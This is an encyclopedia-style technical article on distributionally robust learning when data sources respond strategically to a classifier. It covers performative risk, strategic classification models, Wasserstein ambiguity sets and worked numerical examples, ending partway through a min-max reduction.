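# Distributionally robust learning from strategic data sources

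## Learning from data that reacts to the classifier

Distributionally robust learning from strategic data sources is a branch of machine learning that trains classifiers when the people or firms who supply the data can change it to get a better result, and the trainer does not know exactly how they will do so. It combines two older subjects. Strategic classification trains a classifier against a model of how people respond to it. Distributionally robust optimisation trains against the worst of a range of data distributions, because the true one is unknown.

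Suppose a lender fits a scoring rule to its past borrowers, and the rule rewards a low credit-card balance. Once applicants work this out, some pay the card down a week before applying and run it up again afterwards. The new applicants look safer than the borrowers in the training data but repay no more often. These applicants are called strategic agents, meaning that they supply data and can alter it to get a better decision. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, point out that a bank's loan approvals also alter the population's credit scores even when nobody manipulates anything.

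Ride-sharing is a better-documented case. A platform raises fares when drivers are scarce, to attract more of them, and drivers can create that shortage deliberately. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, relayed interviews with drivers at Reagan National Airport who switched off their apps together five minutes before a plane landed, waited for the fare to rise by $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and switched them on again. Uber replied that the behaviour was not widespread and that it had safeguards against it. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analysed fares at the same airport and found repeated evening surges that did not follow the passenger capacity of arriving planes. They found similar patterns in several other cities among the 137 routes they examined,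 though fares alone cannot prove that drivers caused the surges.

Schröder and colleagues also modelled the drivers' choice as a game, which shows why a platform would struggle to predict them. Two drivers compete for an average of 1.5 customers. With a base fare of 10 and a maximum surcharge of 10, the model's formulas imply that each driver expects to earn 7.5 if both stay online and 15 if both go offline and come back at the higher fare. If only one goes offline, that driver expects about 6.7 and the other about 13.3. So a driver who expects the other to stay online should stay online, and a driver who expects the other to leave should leave. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on how far the drivers trust each other, which the platform cannot see. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Convex-Concave Minmax Problems* (Maheshwari, Chiu and colleagues, 2021) uses ride-sharing as its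 motivating example because the platform must set prices after observing only the drivers' availability, never the decisions behind it.

### Performative risk, optima and stable points

A data point $z = (x, y)$ consists of features $x$ and a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier multiplies the features by its weights $\theta$ to get a score. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the classifier does on $z$. In ordinary training, we assume that $z$ comes from one fixed distribution and look for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss.

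When the data reacts, each $\theta$ brings about its own distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The rule that assigns $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ to $\theta$ is the distribution map, and the quantity that the learner actually pays is the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Here $\theta$ does two jobs. It scores the data, and it also determines which data turns up. The performative optimum is the $\theta$ with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable point $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ satisfies a weaker condition:

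$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

In words: deploy $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$, collect the data that results, retrain on it, and the same classifier comes back.

It is tempting to think that a classifier which survives its own retraining must be a good one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed an example in which it is the worst one available. In one dimension and with simple constants it goes as follows. The weight $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. All agents report the same number, $z = \zeta\theta$, where $\zeta$ is the response strength, the distance agents move per unit of classifier weight. The loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$, so the learner gains when $\theta$ and $z$ have the same sign and pays a penalty for large weights. Substituting $z = \zeta\theta$ gives

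$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \zeta\right)\theta^2.$$

Now let $\zeta = 0.75$. The performative risk is $-\theta^2/4$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$, where it equals $-0.25$. For data at a fixed $z$, the best weight is $\theta = z$, so a learner that starts at $0.8$ sees data at $0.6$ and retrains to $0.6$, then sees data at $0.45$ and retrains to $0.45$, and so on toward the stable point at zero. Its performative risk rises from $-0.16$ to $-0.09$ to about $-0.05$ and finally to $0$, the highest value on the interval. Each round of retraining minimizes the loss on the current data but raises the performative risk, because it ignores that a larger weight would also have increased $z$. Miller and colleagues show that widening the range of permitted weights can make the gap between the stable point and the optimum arbitrarily large. With a weaker response,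 $\zeta = 0.25$, the risk is $\theta^2/4$, and the stable point and the optimum coincide at zero.

To aim for the optimum, the learner therefore has to know what $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ would be for classifiers it has never deployed. Strategic classification derives this from a model of what agents want and what manipulation costs them. Performative prediction, the wider framework that the terms above come from, usually assumes only that similar classifiers lead to similar data. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) draws this contrast.

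Either way, the assumed map will be wrong to some degree, an error called misspecification. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, list several causes. The model of agents' benefits and costs may be mistaken. The learner may fit the map to a whole population but care about a minority that responds differently. Or past deployments may be uninformative. If the data shifts by an unknown matrix times $\theta$, a few deployments reveal that matrix only in the directions in which the deployed classifiers differed. For example, a lender that has varied only the weight on income has learned nothing about how applicants would respond to a weight on savings.

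In the small example, a learner that assumes a response strength of $\zeta = 0.75$ deploys $\theta = 1$ and expects a risk of $-0.25$. If the true response strength is $0.3$, its actual risk is $+0.2$, and it would have done better with $\theta = 0$.

### Worst-case training when the distribution is fixed

Distributionally robust optimisation grew up around a simpler version of this trouble, in which the distribution does not react to anyone and the decision-maker just does not know it. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In place of a single distribution, the learner writes down an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, a family of distributions that it regards as possible, and solves

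$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\mathbb{P} \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathbb{P}}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Scarf's set contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, including some very odd ones. Much of the later work instead uses a neighbourhood, which contains all distributions within a radius $\delta$ of a reference distribution, usually the observed sample. Defining a neighbourhood requires a measure of the distance between two distributions.

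The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a sample contains two applicants, with scores of 600 and 700, each carrying half the mass, and in a second distribution the scores are 610 and 700. Half the mass has moved by 10 points, so the distance is 5. (Moving the 600 to 700 and the 700 to 610 would give the same result, but with an average move of 95 points.) A radius of 5 therefore permits a shift of both applicants by 5 points, of one applicant by 10, or of a twentieth of the total mass from 600 to 700.

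Data points also have labels, so the distance has to include label changes as well as feature changes. Maheshwari and colleagues use the distance between the features plus $\kappa\,|y - y'|$, where $\kappa$ is the weight given to a label change. (Their formal definition squares the feature distance, but their proof works with the unsquared one.) Since labels are $+1$ or $-1$, flipping one adds $2\kappa$ to the distance. In their experiments $\kappa = 0.5$, so flipping one label adds as much as moving one point's features by one unit.

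The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions with finitely many values it is

$$D(\mathbb{P}\,\|\,\mathbb{Q}) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

and it compares the probabilities of each value without any regard to how far apart the values lie. Return to the two applicants at 600 and 700. If the mass shifts from half and half to 70 per cent at 600 and 30 per cent at 700, the KL divergence is about 0.08, while the Wasserstein distance is 20. If one applicant moves from 600 to 610, the Wasserstein distance is only 5, but the KL divergence is infinite, because the sample gave the value 610 no probability at all. The two measures rank these changes in opposite orders. A KL set can make observed cases more or less common, down to removing them, and it can never add a new one, a limitation that the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes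 by saying that KL can suppress scenarios but not "pop" them. Gaming typically produces values that were not in the data before, so the choice matters a good deal for strategic agents.

The radius $\delta$ limits how far the distributions the learner considers can be from its reference. At $\delta = 0$ the ambiguity set contains only the sample distribution, and the problem is ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that once a Wasserstein radius is at least the greatest distance between any two possible data points, the set allows all the mass to be on the single worst point. If scores run from 300 to 850, the reference probabilities therefore stop mattering at a radius of 550.

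One can read the formula as a game with two moves. The learner first commits to $\theta$. An adversary then sees $\theta$ and picks the distribution in the set that maximizes the learner's loss. Because the learner knows this will happen, it chooses the $\theta$ with the smallest worst-case loss.

### Agents and the adversary

In a problem with strategic data, the agents and the adversary both move after the learner, and they are easy to confuse. The agents are real and pursue their own benefit. Their interests may conflict with the learner's, be indifferent to them, or serve them, as in the small example with $\zeta = 0.75$. The adversary is a calculation device that represents what the learner does not know. It always maximises the learner's loss, subject only to the limit set by the radius.

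The learner could skip modelling the agents and treat them as part of the adversary. It would have to place the ambiguity set around the data as it looked before anyone reacted and make the radius large enough to cover every reaction. In the small example, the set would be centred at $z = 0$ with a radius of at least $0.75$. With a radius of $0.75$, the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2 + 0.75\,|\theta|$, which is smallest at $\theta = 0$. The learner then gets none of the available gain, because it assumes that agents will move in the most harmful direction when it has good reason to expect the opposite. The reverse policy, trusting the model of the agents completely, produced the loss of $0.2$ above.

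Maheshwari and colleagues separate strategic from adversarial shifts in their formulation. The strategic component is the predictable shift from the original data to $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and the adversarial component is any possible difference between that prediction and the true distribution. Drift over time, which Drusvyatskiy and Xiao distinguish from shifts that the classifier causes, fits naturally in the adversarial component because a model of the agents' response does not predict it.

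### The combined objective

Putting the pieces together gives the problem that the rest of the theory tries to solve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\mathbb{P}\,:\,W(\mathbb{P},\,\hat{\mathcal{D}}_n(\theta)) \le \delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathbb{P}}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The ambiguity set is centred on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_n(\theta)$, which puts equal mass on each of the $n$ sampled agents' responses to $\theta$. The maximum is over all distributions within $\delta$ of this centre in Wasserstein distance $W$. The expectation is the learner's average loss under the distribution the adversary picks, and the outer minimum chooses the classifier. Unlike in the fixed-distribution problem, the ambiguity set moves when the learner changes $\theta$, because the agents' responses change. When $\delta = 0$, the formula reduces to minimising performative risk on the sample. If agents do not respond, the centre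 is fixed and the problem is ordinary distributionally robust optimisation.

The small example can be solved completely. The loss is linear in $z$, so the worst the adversary can do is to shift the average of $z$ by $\delta$ in the direction that hurts, which adds $\delta|\theta|$ to the performative risk. With an assumed response strength of $0.75$ the learner minimises

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2 + \delta\,|\theta|.$$

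For $\delta = 0.2$ the best choice is still $\theta = \pm 1$, with a worst-case risk of $-0.05$. The learner's risk is guaranteed to be no higher than this for any true response strength between $0.55$ and $0.95$, and it equals $-0.05$ at $0.55$. Xue and Sun state the general principle that the true performative risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk if the ambiguity set contains the distribution that $\theta$ brings about. For $\delta = 0.3$ the best choice jumps to $\theta = 0$. This protects the learner when the true strength is $0.3$, but raises the risk by $0.25$ if the original estimate was right.

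Ambiguity sets that change with the decision were studied in operations research before they were applied to strategic data, for example in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018). The later papers do not all solve the same version of the problem. Xue and Sun measure distance by KL divergence and write the radius as $\rho$. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) keeps the Wasserstein distance but lets the size of the set vary with the classifier, and it looks for a stable point instead of an optimum.

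A computer cannot minimise the objective directly as written, because the maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions. Including the agents' responses can also make a convex loss non-convex, so that a downhill search is no longer guaranteed to end at the best classifier. The extent to which these problems can be solved depends on the assumptions made about the agents.

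## How agents respond and how strategic classification trains against them

The ambiguity set in the combined objective is centred on a prediction, taken from strategic classification, of what each agent will submit once it knows the classifier. The agent gains from a better score or decision but incurs a manipulation cost for moving its features away from their true values. Its best response is to submit the features that maximise the gain minus the cost.

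### Games in which the learner moves first

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied a learner and a data-altering adversary who choose simultaneously and whose interests need not be exactly opposed. They found conditions under which the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. But a spam sender can probe a filter before writing the next campaign. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore used a Stackelberg game, in which the learner (the leader) commits first and the sender (the follower) reacts to what it sees.

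The 2011 model treats all senders, honest or not, as one data generator. The generator's cost for altering a message is proportional to the squared distance the message moves. To predict the generator's reaction, the learner has to know this cost and how heavily a high spam score counts in the generator's objective. Even with this information, the computation is difficult because the learner's minimisation problem contains the generator's. Such nested problems can be NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Brückner and Scheffer settled for a reformulation for which standard solvers can find a local optimum.

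*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the subject its name and its usual form. The learner publishes a rule that accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$) each agent. An agent's payoff is the decision minus its manipulation cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected agent changes its features only if it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The learner's payoff is the share of agents whose final decision matches the correct label for their original features.

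In the running example, a school has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well, but parents can buy books to get their children admitted. Suppose each book costs 0.02, in units where acceptance is worth 2, and the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 200 books. If it requires 200, every family with more than 100 will qualify. If it requires 300, it admits exactly the children it wanted, because a family with 201 books will buy 99 more, while a family with 200 would have to spend 2, the full value of acceptance, and so buys none.

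This works for any number of features as long as the cost is separable, which roughly means that each set of features has a score and an agent's cost of moving is the difference between its final and starting scores. Whether an agent can get accepted then depends only on the lowest score among the accepted features, so the learner can replace any rule with a cutoff on the score without changing who is finally accepted. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries one cutoff for each training example, counts the mistakes each would make after agents respond, and keeps the one with the fewest. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, including when the learner knows every true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) turns to local optima in strategic classification because finding the global one is intractable.

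The learner in this model must know the cost function, which is the same for everyone, and must have training data that nobody has manipulated. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm with an incorrect cost function on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They distorted the cost weights and left out part of the true cost, but the algorithm still beat a standard linear classifier once spammers gamed even slightly. However, the assumed cost was a noisy copy of the main part of the true one, and a real learner may not have such a close estimate.

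### Agents whose costs the learner does not know

Under the school's solution, a family with 250 books must buy 50 more that nobody will read, even though it already deserves a place by the school's own standard. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) object to this kind of outcome in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*. They argue that a spam filter's accuracy should not depend on honest senders disguising their mail too. In their model, only agents with true label $-1$ manipulate their features, while agents with label $+1$ submit their true features.

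Take an agent with true features $x$, label $-1$ and a cost function $g$ of its own. It submits

$$b(\theta) \in \arg\max_{x'}\ \langle x', \theta\rangle - g(x' - x),$$

where $\langle x', \theta\rangle$ is the score, the sum of the features times their weights. The learner sees $b(\theta)$ and afterwards the label. For a manipulating agent it never sees $x$ or $g$, and both may differ from one agent to the next.

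The agent here values the score itself, whereas in Hardt and colleagues' game it values only the decision. An applicant far above the cutoff therefore still tries to raise their score, and so does one who cannot reach it. This is an odd model of a yes-or-no decision, but a reasonable one if, say, a lender sets the interest rate by the score. Its mathematical advantage is that responses no longer jump when the classifier changes slightly.

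Dong and colleagues require the cost $g$ to be convex, positive for every nonzero move $v$, and homogeneous of some degree $p > 1$, so that $g(tv) = t^p g(v)$ for any $t > 0$. Doubling a move therefore more than doubles its cost. Any norm raised to a power above one meets these conditions, including norms that make some features cost more to change than others.

Dropping these conditions causes real trouble. If the cost is simply the distance moved ($p = 1$), an agent facing small weights does nothing, and an agent facing large ones gains by moving without limit. The same happens if one feature is free to change and the classifier gives it any weight at all. (In the school's game free moves do no such damage, since the prize is never more than 2.)

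### The agent's score after responding

The three conditions imply that the agent's score after it responds is a convex function of $\theta$.

Let $v = x' - x$ be the agent's move. The original score $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ does not depend on $v$, so the agent only has to maximise $\langle v,\theta\rangle - g(v)$, and we call the maximum $g^*(\theta)$. For fixed $v$, this expression is linear in $\theta$ plus a constant. The maximum of such functions is convex, so $g^*$ is convex.

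But $g^*$ is the agent's gain after costs, and the learner cares about the rise in the score before costs. Homogeneity links the two. Let $v^*$ be the best move, and consider scaling it by a factor $t$. The net gain becomes $t\langle v^*,\theta\rangle - t^p g(v^*)$. Since $v^*$ is already the best, this must peak at $t = 1$, and setting the slope there to zero gives

$$\langle v^*,\theta\rangle = p\, g(v^*).$$

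The agent spends exactly a fraction $1/p$ of its score increase on manipulation and keeps the rest. Define $q$ by $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The part it keeps is $1/q$ of the increase, so the increase is $q\,g^*(\theta)$, and the final score is

$$\langle b(\theta),\theta\rangle = \langle x,\theta\rangle + q\,g^*(\theta).$$

The lemma follows because the sum of a linear function and a convex function is convex. It holds for each agent separately, so the population can have any mixture of costs. If an agent has several equally good responses, they all produce the same score, so the learner doesn't need to guess which one the agent will pick.

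The standard special case has the quadratic cost $g(v) = \|v\|^2/(2\zeta)$. Setting the gradient of $\langle v,\theta\rangle - \|v\|^2/(2\zeta)$ to zero gives $v = \zeta\theta$, so

$$b(\theta) = x + \zeta\theta, \qquad \langle b(\theta),\theta\rangle = \langle x,\theta\rangle + \zeta\|\theta\|^2.$$

With weights $\theta = (2, 1)$ and response strength $\zeta = 0.1$, the agent raises its features by 0.2 and 0.1. Its score rises by 0.5, and its manipulation cost is half that, 0.25. If the learner doubles both weights, agents move twice as far and each unit of movement adds twice as much to the score, so the score rises by 2. Every manipulating agent with the same $\zeta$ shifts by the same vector, whatever its starting features $x$. Brückner and Scheffer had already derived this response for a generator whose loss is linear in the score, with the sign reversed because a high score in their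 model means spam. Maheshwari and colleagues adopt Dong and colleagues' assumptions and use the quadratic response in their experiments.

### When the training loss stays convex

The convexity of the score makes the training loss convex. The logistic loss on an agent with score $s$ and label $y$ is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. For a negative agent this is $\log(1+e^{s})$, which is convex and increasing in $s$. An increasing convex function of a convex function is convex, so the loss on a manipulating agent is convex in $\theta$. A positive agent does not respond, so its score is linear in $\theta$ and its loss is also convex. The total loss is a sum of convex terms, so a downhill search will find its minimum. The same argument covers the hinge loss $\max\{0, 1-ys\}$, which support vector machines use.

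When positive agents respond as well, the learner's loss may no longer be convex. A positive agent's loss *decreases* as its score rises, and a decreasing function of a convex function need not be convex. For example, a single positive agent with one feature, $x = 0$, and $\zeta = 1$ has loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta^2})$ after it responds. This is about 0.31 at $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$, but 0.69 halfway between them, at $\theta = 0$. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. The loss is lower on both sides of zero because any nonzero weight, positive or negative, gives the agent a reason to raise its score.

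*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) shows how this problem arises, and how to fix it, when every agent wants to be accepted. Let $r(\theta)$ be the largest score increase that any agent would find worthwhile, which is convex in $\theta$. The paper's hinge loss for a positive agent is $\max\{0,\ 1 - \langle x,\theta\rangle - r(\theta)\}$, and the minus sign in front of $r$ can make the loss non-convex. Adding $r(\theta)$ gives $\max\{r(\theta),\ 1 - \langle x,\theta\rangle\}$, which is convex. A penalty of $r(\theta)$ times the share of positive agents therefore makes the average loss over the population convex. However, the learner then minimises a different objective, which discourages large weights even where positive agents' responses would have helped.

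Whether positive agents respond depends on the application. In one setting of Brückner and Scheffer's model of email, the sender added about 15 words to the average spam message and deleted about 18, but made only one or two changes of either kind to a legitimate message. These figures are optimal responses computed in the model, not observations of real senders, but the model did not forbid honest senders to adapt. Legitimate messages already get through, so their senders have little to gain by changing them. The assumption that positive agents don't respond is harder to defend in lending, where an applicant who would repay has every reason to pay down a card before applying, just as one who would default does. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also point to work on online learning by Harris and colleagues that assumes only positive agents respond.

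### Training with a known response

A learner that knows the true features and the response strength can write the response into the loss and train as usual. With the logistic loss and quadratic costs it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\langle x_i,\theta\rangle}\right) + \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\log\!\left(1+e^{\langle x_i,\theta\rangle+\zeta\|\theta\|^2}\right)\right].$$

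The extra term $\zeta\|\theta\|^2$ resembles the penalty on large weights that many methods add to prevent overfitting, but it has a different origin and applies only to negative agents.

In a simple example, half the agents are at $x = 1$ with label $+1$, half are at $x = -1$ with label $-1$, and the classifier has a single weight $\theta$ and no intercept. If nobody responds, the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, so the learner picks the largest weight it is allowed. If negative agents respond with $\zeta = 0.5$, their score is $-\theta + 0.5\,\theta^2$, which is positive once $\theta$ exceeds 2. A learner that ignored these responses and chose a weight above 2 would therefore accept everybody. The objective above is smallest at $\theta \approx 1.47$. At that weight, negative agents raise their score from $-1.47$ to $-0.39$, and the classifier still rejects all of them.

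### Learning from the responses themselves

Dong and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner knows any of this. In each round the learner deploys a classifier, one agent responds, and the learner sees the submitted features and the label. An opponent may have chosen the whole sequence of agents in advance. The learner is evaluated by its Stackelberg regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single classifier in hindsight. The second loss is calculated using the responses agents would have made to that classifier, whereas ordinary regret would hold the submitted data fixed.

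When a positive agent arrives, its features are true and the learner can compute the gradient of the loss exactly. When a negative agent arrives, the learner knows only the loss at the classifier it deployed, because it cannot tell what the agent would have sent to a slightly different one. For those rounds Dong and colleagues use a trick from Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan. The learner deploys $\theta + rS$, where $S$ is a random direction of length one and $r$ a small number, observes the loss $L$, and takes

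$$\frac{d}{r}\,L(\theta + rS)\,S$$

as its estimate of the gradient, with $d$ the number of features.

The learner can estimate the slope of its loss from one loss value per round. In one dimension, it deploys $\theta + r$ or $\theta - r$ with equal probability, and its estimate is $L(\theta+r)/r$ or $-L(\theta-r)/r$, respectively. The average of the two estimates is $\big(L(\theta+r) - L(\theta-r)\big)/(2r)$, the slope between the two points. Each estimate is very noisy, so the method needs many rounds to average the noise away.

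After $n$ rounds, the regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ if no agents are strategic, and to $\sqrt{d}\,n^{3/4}$ if a fixed share of them are, where $d$ is the number of features. To halve the average regret per agent, the learner therefore needs four times as many agents in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second. A more elaborate algorithm by Bubeck, Lee and Eldan achieves $\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors, but multiplies it by $d^{9.5}$, which is about three billion for ten features.

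This approach handles unknown and varied costs, a large step beyond assuming a single known cost function. It still relies on the convexity lemma, which assumes linear benefits, homogeneous costs, honest positive agents and exact best responses. Dong and colleagues leave open what happens if agents optimise only approximately. The learner must also be free to experiment on people for a long time. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld observe that a bound on regret does not guarantee how well any single deployment performs.

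### Optimising performative risk directly

Miller and colleagues start from the distribution map, make no assumptions about individual agents, and ask when the performative risk is convex. The parameter $\theta$ both scores the data and determines its distribution. Ordinary convexity of the loss covers only the scoring, so they introduce a condition called mixture dominance for the effect on the distribution. It requires that, under any fixed scoring rule, the expected loss on the data induced by the average of two classifiers is no greater than the expected loss on an equal mixture of the data each induces separately. The same must hold for unequal weightings. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this as the crucial property behind the convexity result.

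Convexity in each job separately is not enough. In the small example with data at $z = \zeta\theta$, the term $-\theta z$ is linear in $\theta$ for fixed $z$ and linear in $z$ for fixed $\theta$, yet substituting the response gives $-\zeta\theta^2$, which curves downward. The loss needs enough upward curvature of its own to compensate. Let $\gamma$ be the least curvature of the loss in $\theta$, and let $\beta$ limit how fast its gradient changes as the data moves. Miller and colleagues prove that under mixture dominance the performative risk is convex if

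$$\zeta \le \frac{\gamma}{2\beta},$$

where $\zeta$ stands for the greatest distance the distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in $\theta$. When every agent responds with $x + \zeta\theta$, this is the same $\zeta$ as before.

In the small example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the threshold is one half. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining converges when $\zeta < \gamma/\beta$, which is 1 here. The example uses $\zeta = 0.75$, which is between one half and 1, and this is why retraining reliably converged to the worst classifier available.

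For some losses, the threshold does not matter. If $z$ is normally distributed around $\zeta\theta$ and the loss is $(z-\theta)^2/2$, the performative risk is $(\zeta-1)^2\theta^2/2$ plus a constant, which is convex for every $\zeta$. With the logistic loss, however, the guarantee holds only for weak responses. Dong and colleagues' result does not require weak responses, because it excludes the positive agents whose responses cause the difficulty.

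Once the risk is convex, a learner can minimise it with the same random perturbations as before. For $d$ features and a final error of $\Delta$, this takes on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Miller and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer samples when the data shifts by $M\theta$, where $M$ is an unknown matrix. The learner first deploys random classifiers and estimates $M$ by regressing the observed data on the weights $\theta$. It then deploys $\theta = 0$, which gives agents nothing to respond to, and collects unmanipulated data points $z_j$. Finally, it minimises the average of $\ell(z_j + \hat{M}\theta;\,\theta)$ without further deployments, treating the estimate $\hat{M}$ as exact.

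This two-stage method needs about $d/\Delta$ samples when the data has roughly as many dimensions as the classifier. For ten features and an error of 0.01, that is 1,000 samples, compared with 1,000,000 for the perturbation method, ignoring constant factors. In a simulated credit market, the two-stage method converged within a few thousand samples, while the perturbation method had not fully converged after a million. But the simulated applicants responded with exactly $x + \zeta\theta$, the form that the first stage fits, so the simulation did not test the method when that form is wrong.

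### One response at a time

Each of these methods trains the learner against a single model of how agents behave. In the example with agents at $1$ and $-1$, the learner that assumed $\zeta = 0.5$ chose $\theta \approx 1.47$. That classifier gives a negative agent a score of $-1.47 + 2.15\,\zeta$, which becomes positive when $\zeta$ passes 0.68. If agents move a little over a third further than expected, the learner accepts all of them, and its accuracy drops from 100 per cent to 50. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any error in the assumed cost weights, there is some population on which accuracy drops this much, so they train against a set of possible costs.

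Estimating the response from data makes such errors less likely but doesn't make the classifier more robust to them. If applicants take some months to work out what a new scoring rule favours, they will respond less to the random classifiers in Miller and colleagues' first stage than to the final classifier, and the second stage will use this low estimate as if it were correct. Dong and colleagues' learner would adjust as its losses rose, but only after making bad decisions, and only if the agents still responded in the way that keeps the loss convex.

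Maheshwari and colleagues criticise the earlier work on optimising decision-dependent risk for ignoring misspecification. Its training objective does not account for uncertainty about how agents respond, so a learner who is certain that $\zeta = 0.5$ deploys the same classifier as one whose best guess is 0.5 but who would not rule out 0.8.

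## Turning strategic responses and worst-case shifts into one min-max problem

A learner who is unsure about $\zeta$ can protect itself by minimising the combined objective, but the inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions. In Theorem 5.3, Maheshwari and colleagues replace this maximum with one over finitely many variables. The result is a convex-concave min-max problem, meaning that its objective is convex in the learner's variables and concave in the adversary's.

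Most of the proof predates its use on strategic data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, found the reduction for the logistic loss and a fixed distribution. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization*, extended it to a wider family of losses and wrote it as a min-max problem. Maheshwari and colleagues then replaced the fixed data points in the earlier proofs with the agents' responses. This substitution works only under some restrictions on the adversary, and the printed theorem contains errors that would affect anyone who implemented it directly.

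### The loss and the adversary's options

The reduction covers losses of the form $\phi(s) - ys$, where $s$ is the score, $y$ the label and $\phi$ a convex function. The logistic loss has this form once we double it. With

$$\phi(s) = 2\log\left(e^{s/2} + e^{-s/2}\right),$$

the expression $\phi(s) - ys$ equals $2\log(1+e^{-ys})$. Doubling the loss does not change which classifier is best.

Agent $i$ has true features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, and submits $b_i(\theta)$. As in Dong and colleagues' model, only negative agents manipulate. Let $s_i(\theta) = \langle b_i(\theta),\theta\rangle$ be the agent's score after it responds. This score is linear in $\theta$ for a positive agent and, by the convexity lemma, convex for a negative agent.

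Each submitted point $(b_i(\theta), y_i)$ starts with mass $1/n$. The adversary has a total budget of $\delta$ for changing these points. Moving mass to any other features uses the mass times the distance moved, and changing a positive label to $-1$ uses $2\kappa$ per unit of mass. The adversary cannot change a negative label to $+1$.

### Replacing the budget with a price

Since the centre consists of $n$ points, choosing a distribution means deciding where each point's mass goes. The mass of a point may all go to one place or be split among several. The points affect one another only through the shared budget, because moving one point's mass farther leaves less of the budget for the others.

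A price removes this link. Suppose the adversary has no budget, but pays $\alpha$ per unit of cost and receives $\alpha\delta$ at the start. Every distribution it could afford before is still available, and its payments for that distribution come to at most $\alpha\delta$. The new arrangement is therefore at least as good for the adversary as the old one. So for any $\alpha \ge 0$, the worst-case loss is at most

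$$\alpha\delta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sup_{(x,y)}\Big[\phi(\langle x,\theta\rangle) - y\langle x,\theta\rangle - \alpha\|x-b_i(\theta)\| - \alpha\kappa|y-y_i|\Big],$$

where $y$ ranges over the labels that the adversary may give to point $i$. Each term now involves one point and one destination, so the distributions have disappeared.

This bound is loose when $\alpha$ is large, because a large constant is added to it, and when $\alpha$ is small, because the adversary faces little penalty for moving mass. For any $\delta > 0$, the lowest bound over all values of $\alpha$ equals the worst-case loss. Yu and colleagues take this result from a general duality theorem by Shapiro. The learner can therefore treat $\alpha$ as one more variable to minimise over.

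### When it pays to move the features

If the adversary moves one point a distance $r$ and keeps its label fixed, the point's score changes by at most $r\|\theta\|$. If the slope of $\phi$ is at most $L$ in absolute value, the slope of the loss $\phi(s) - ys$ is at most $L+1$ in absolute value, so the loss rises by at most $(L+1)\,r\,\|\theta\|$. The adversary's penalty for the move is $\alpha r$.

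If $\alpha \ge (L+1)\|\theta\|$, no move is worth its price and the best destination is $b_i(\theta)$ itself. If $\alpha$ is lower and the loss does approach the slope $L+1$, the adversary can gain without limit. A convex function that becomes steep in some direction stays at least as steep from there on, so every further unit of distance yields more than it costs, and the supremum is infinite. (The appendix of Maheshwari and colleagues has minus infinity at this step, but the lemma they quote from Yu and colleagues has plus infinity.) The learner would never choose such a price, which gives the constraint

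$$(L+1)\,\|\theta\| \le \alpha.$$

For the doubled logistic loss $L = 1$, so $\alpha$ must be at least $2\|\theta\|$.

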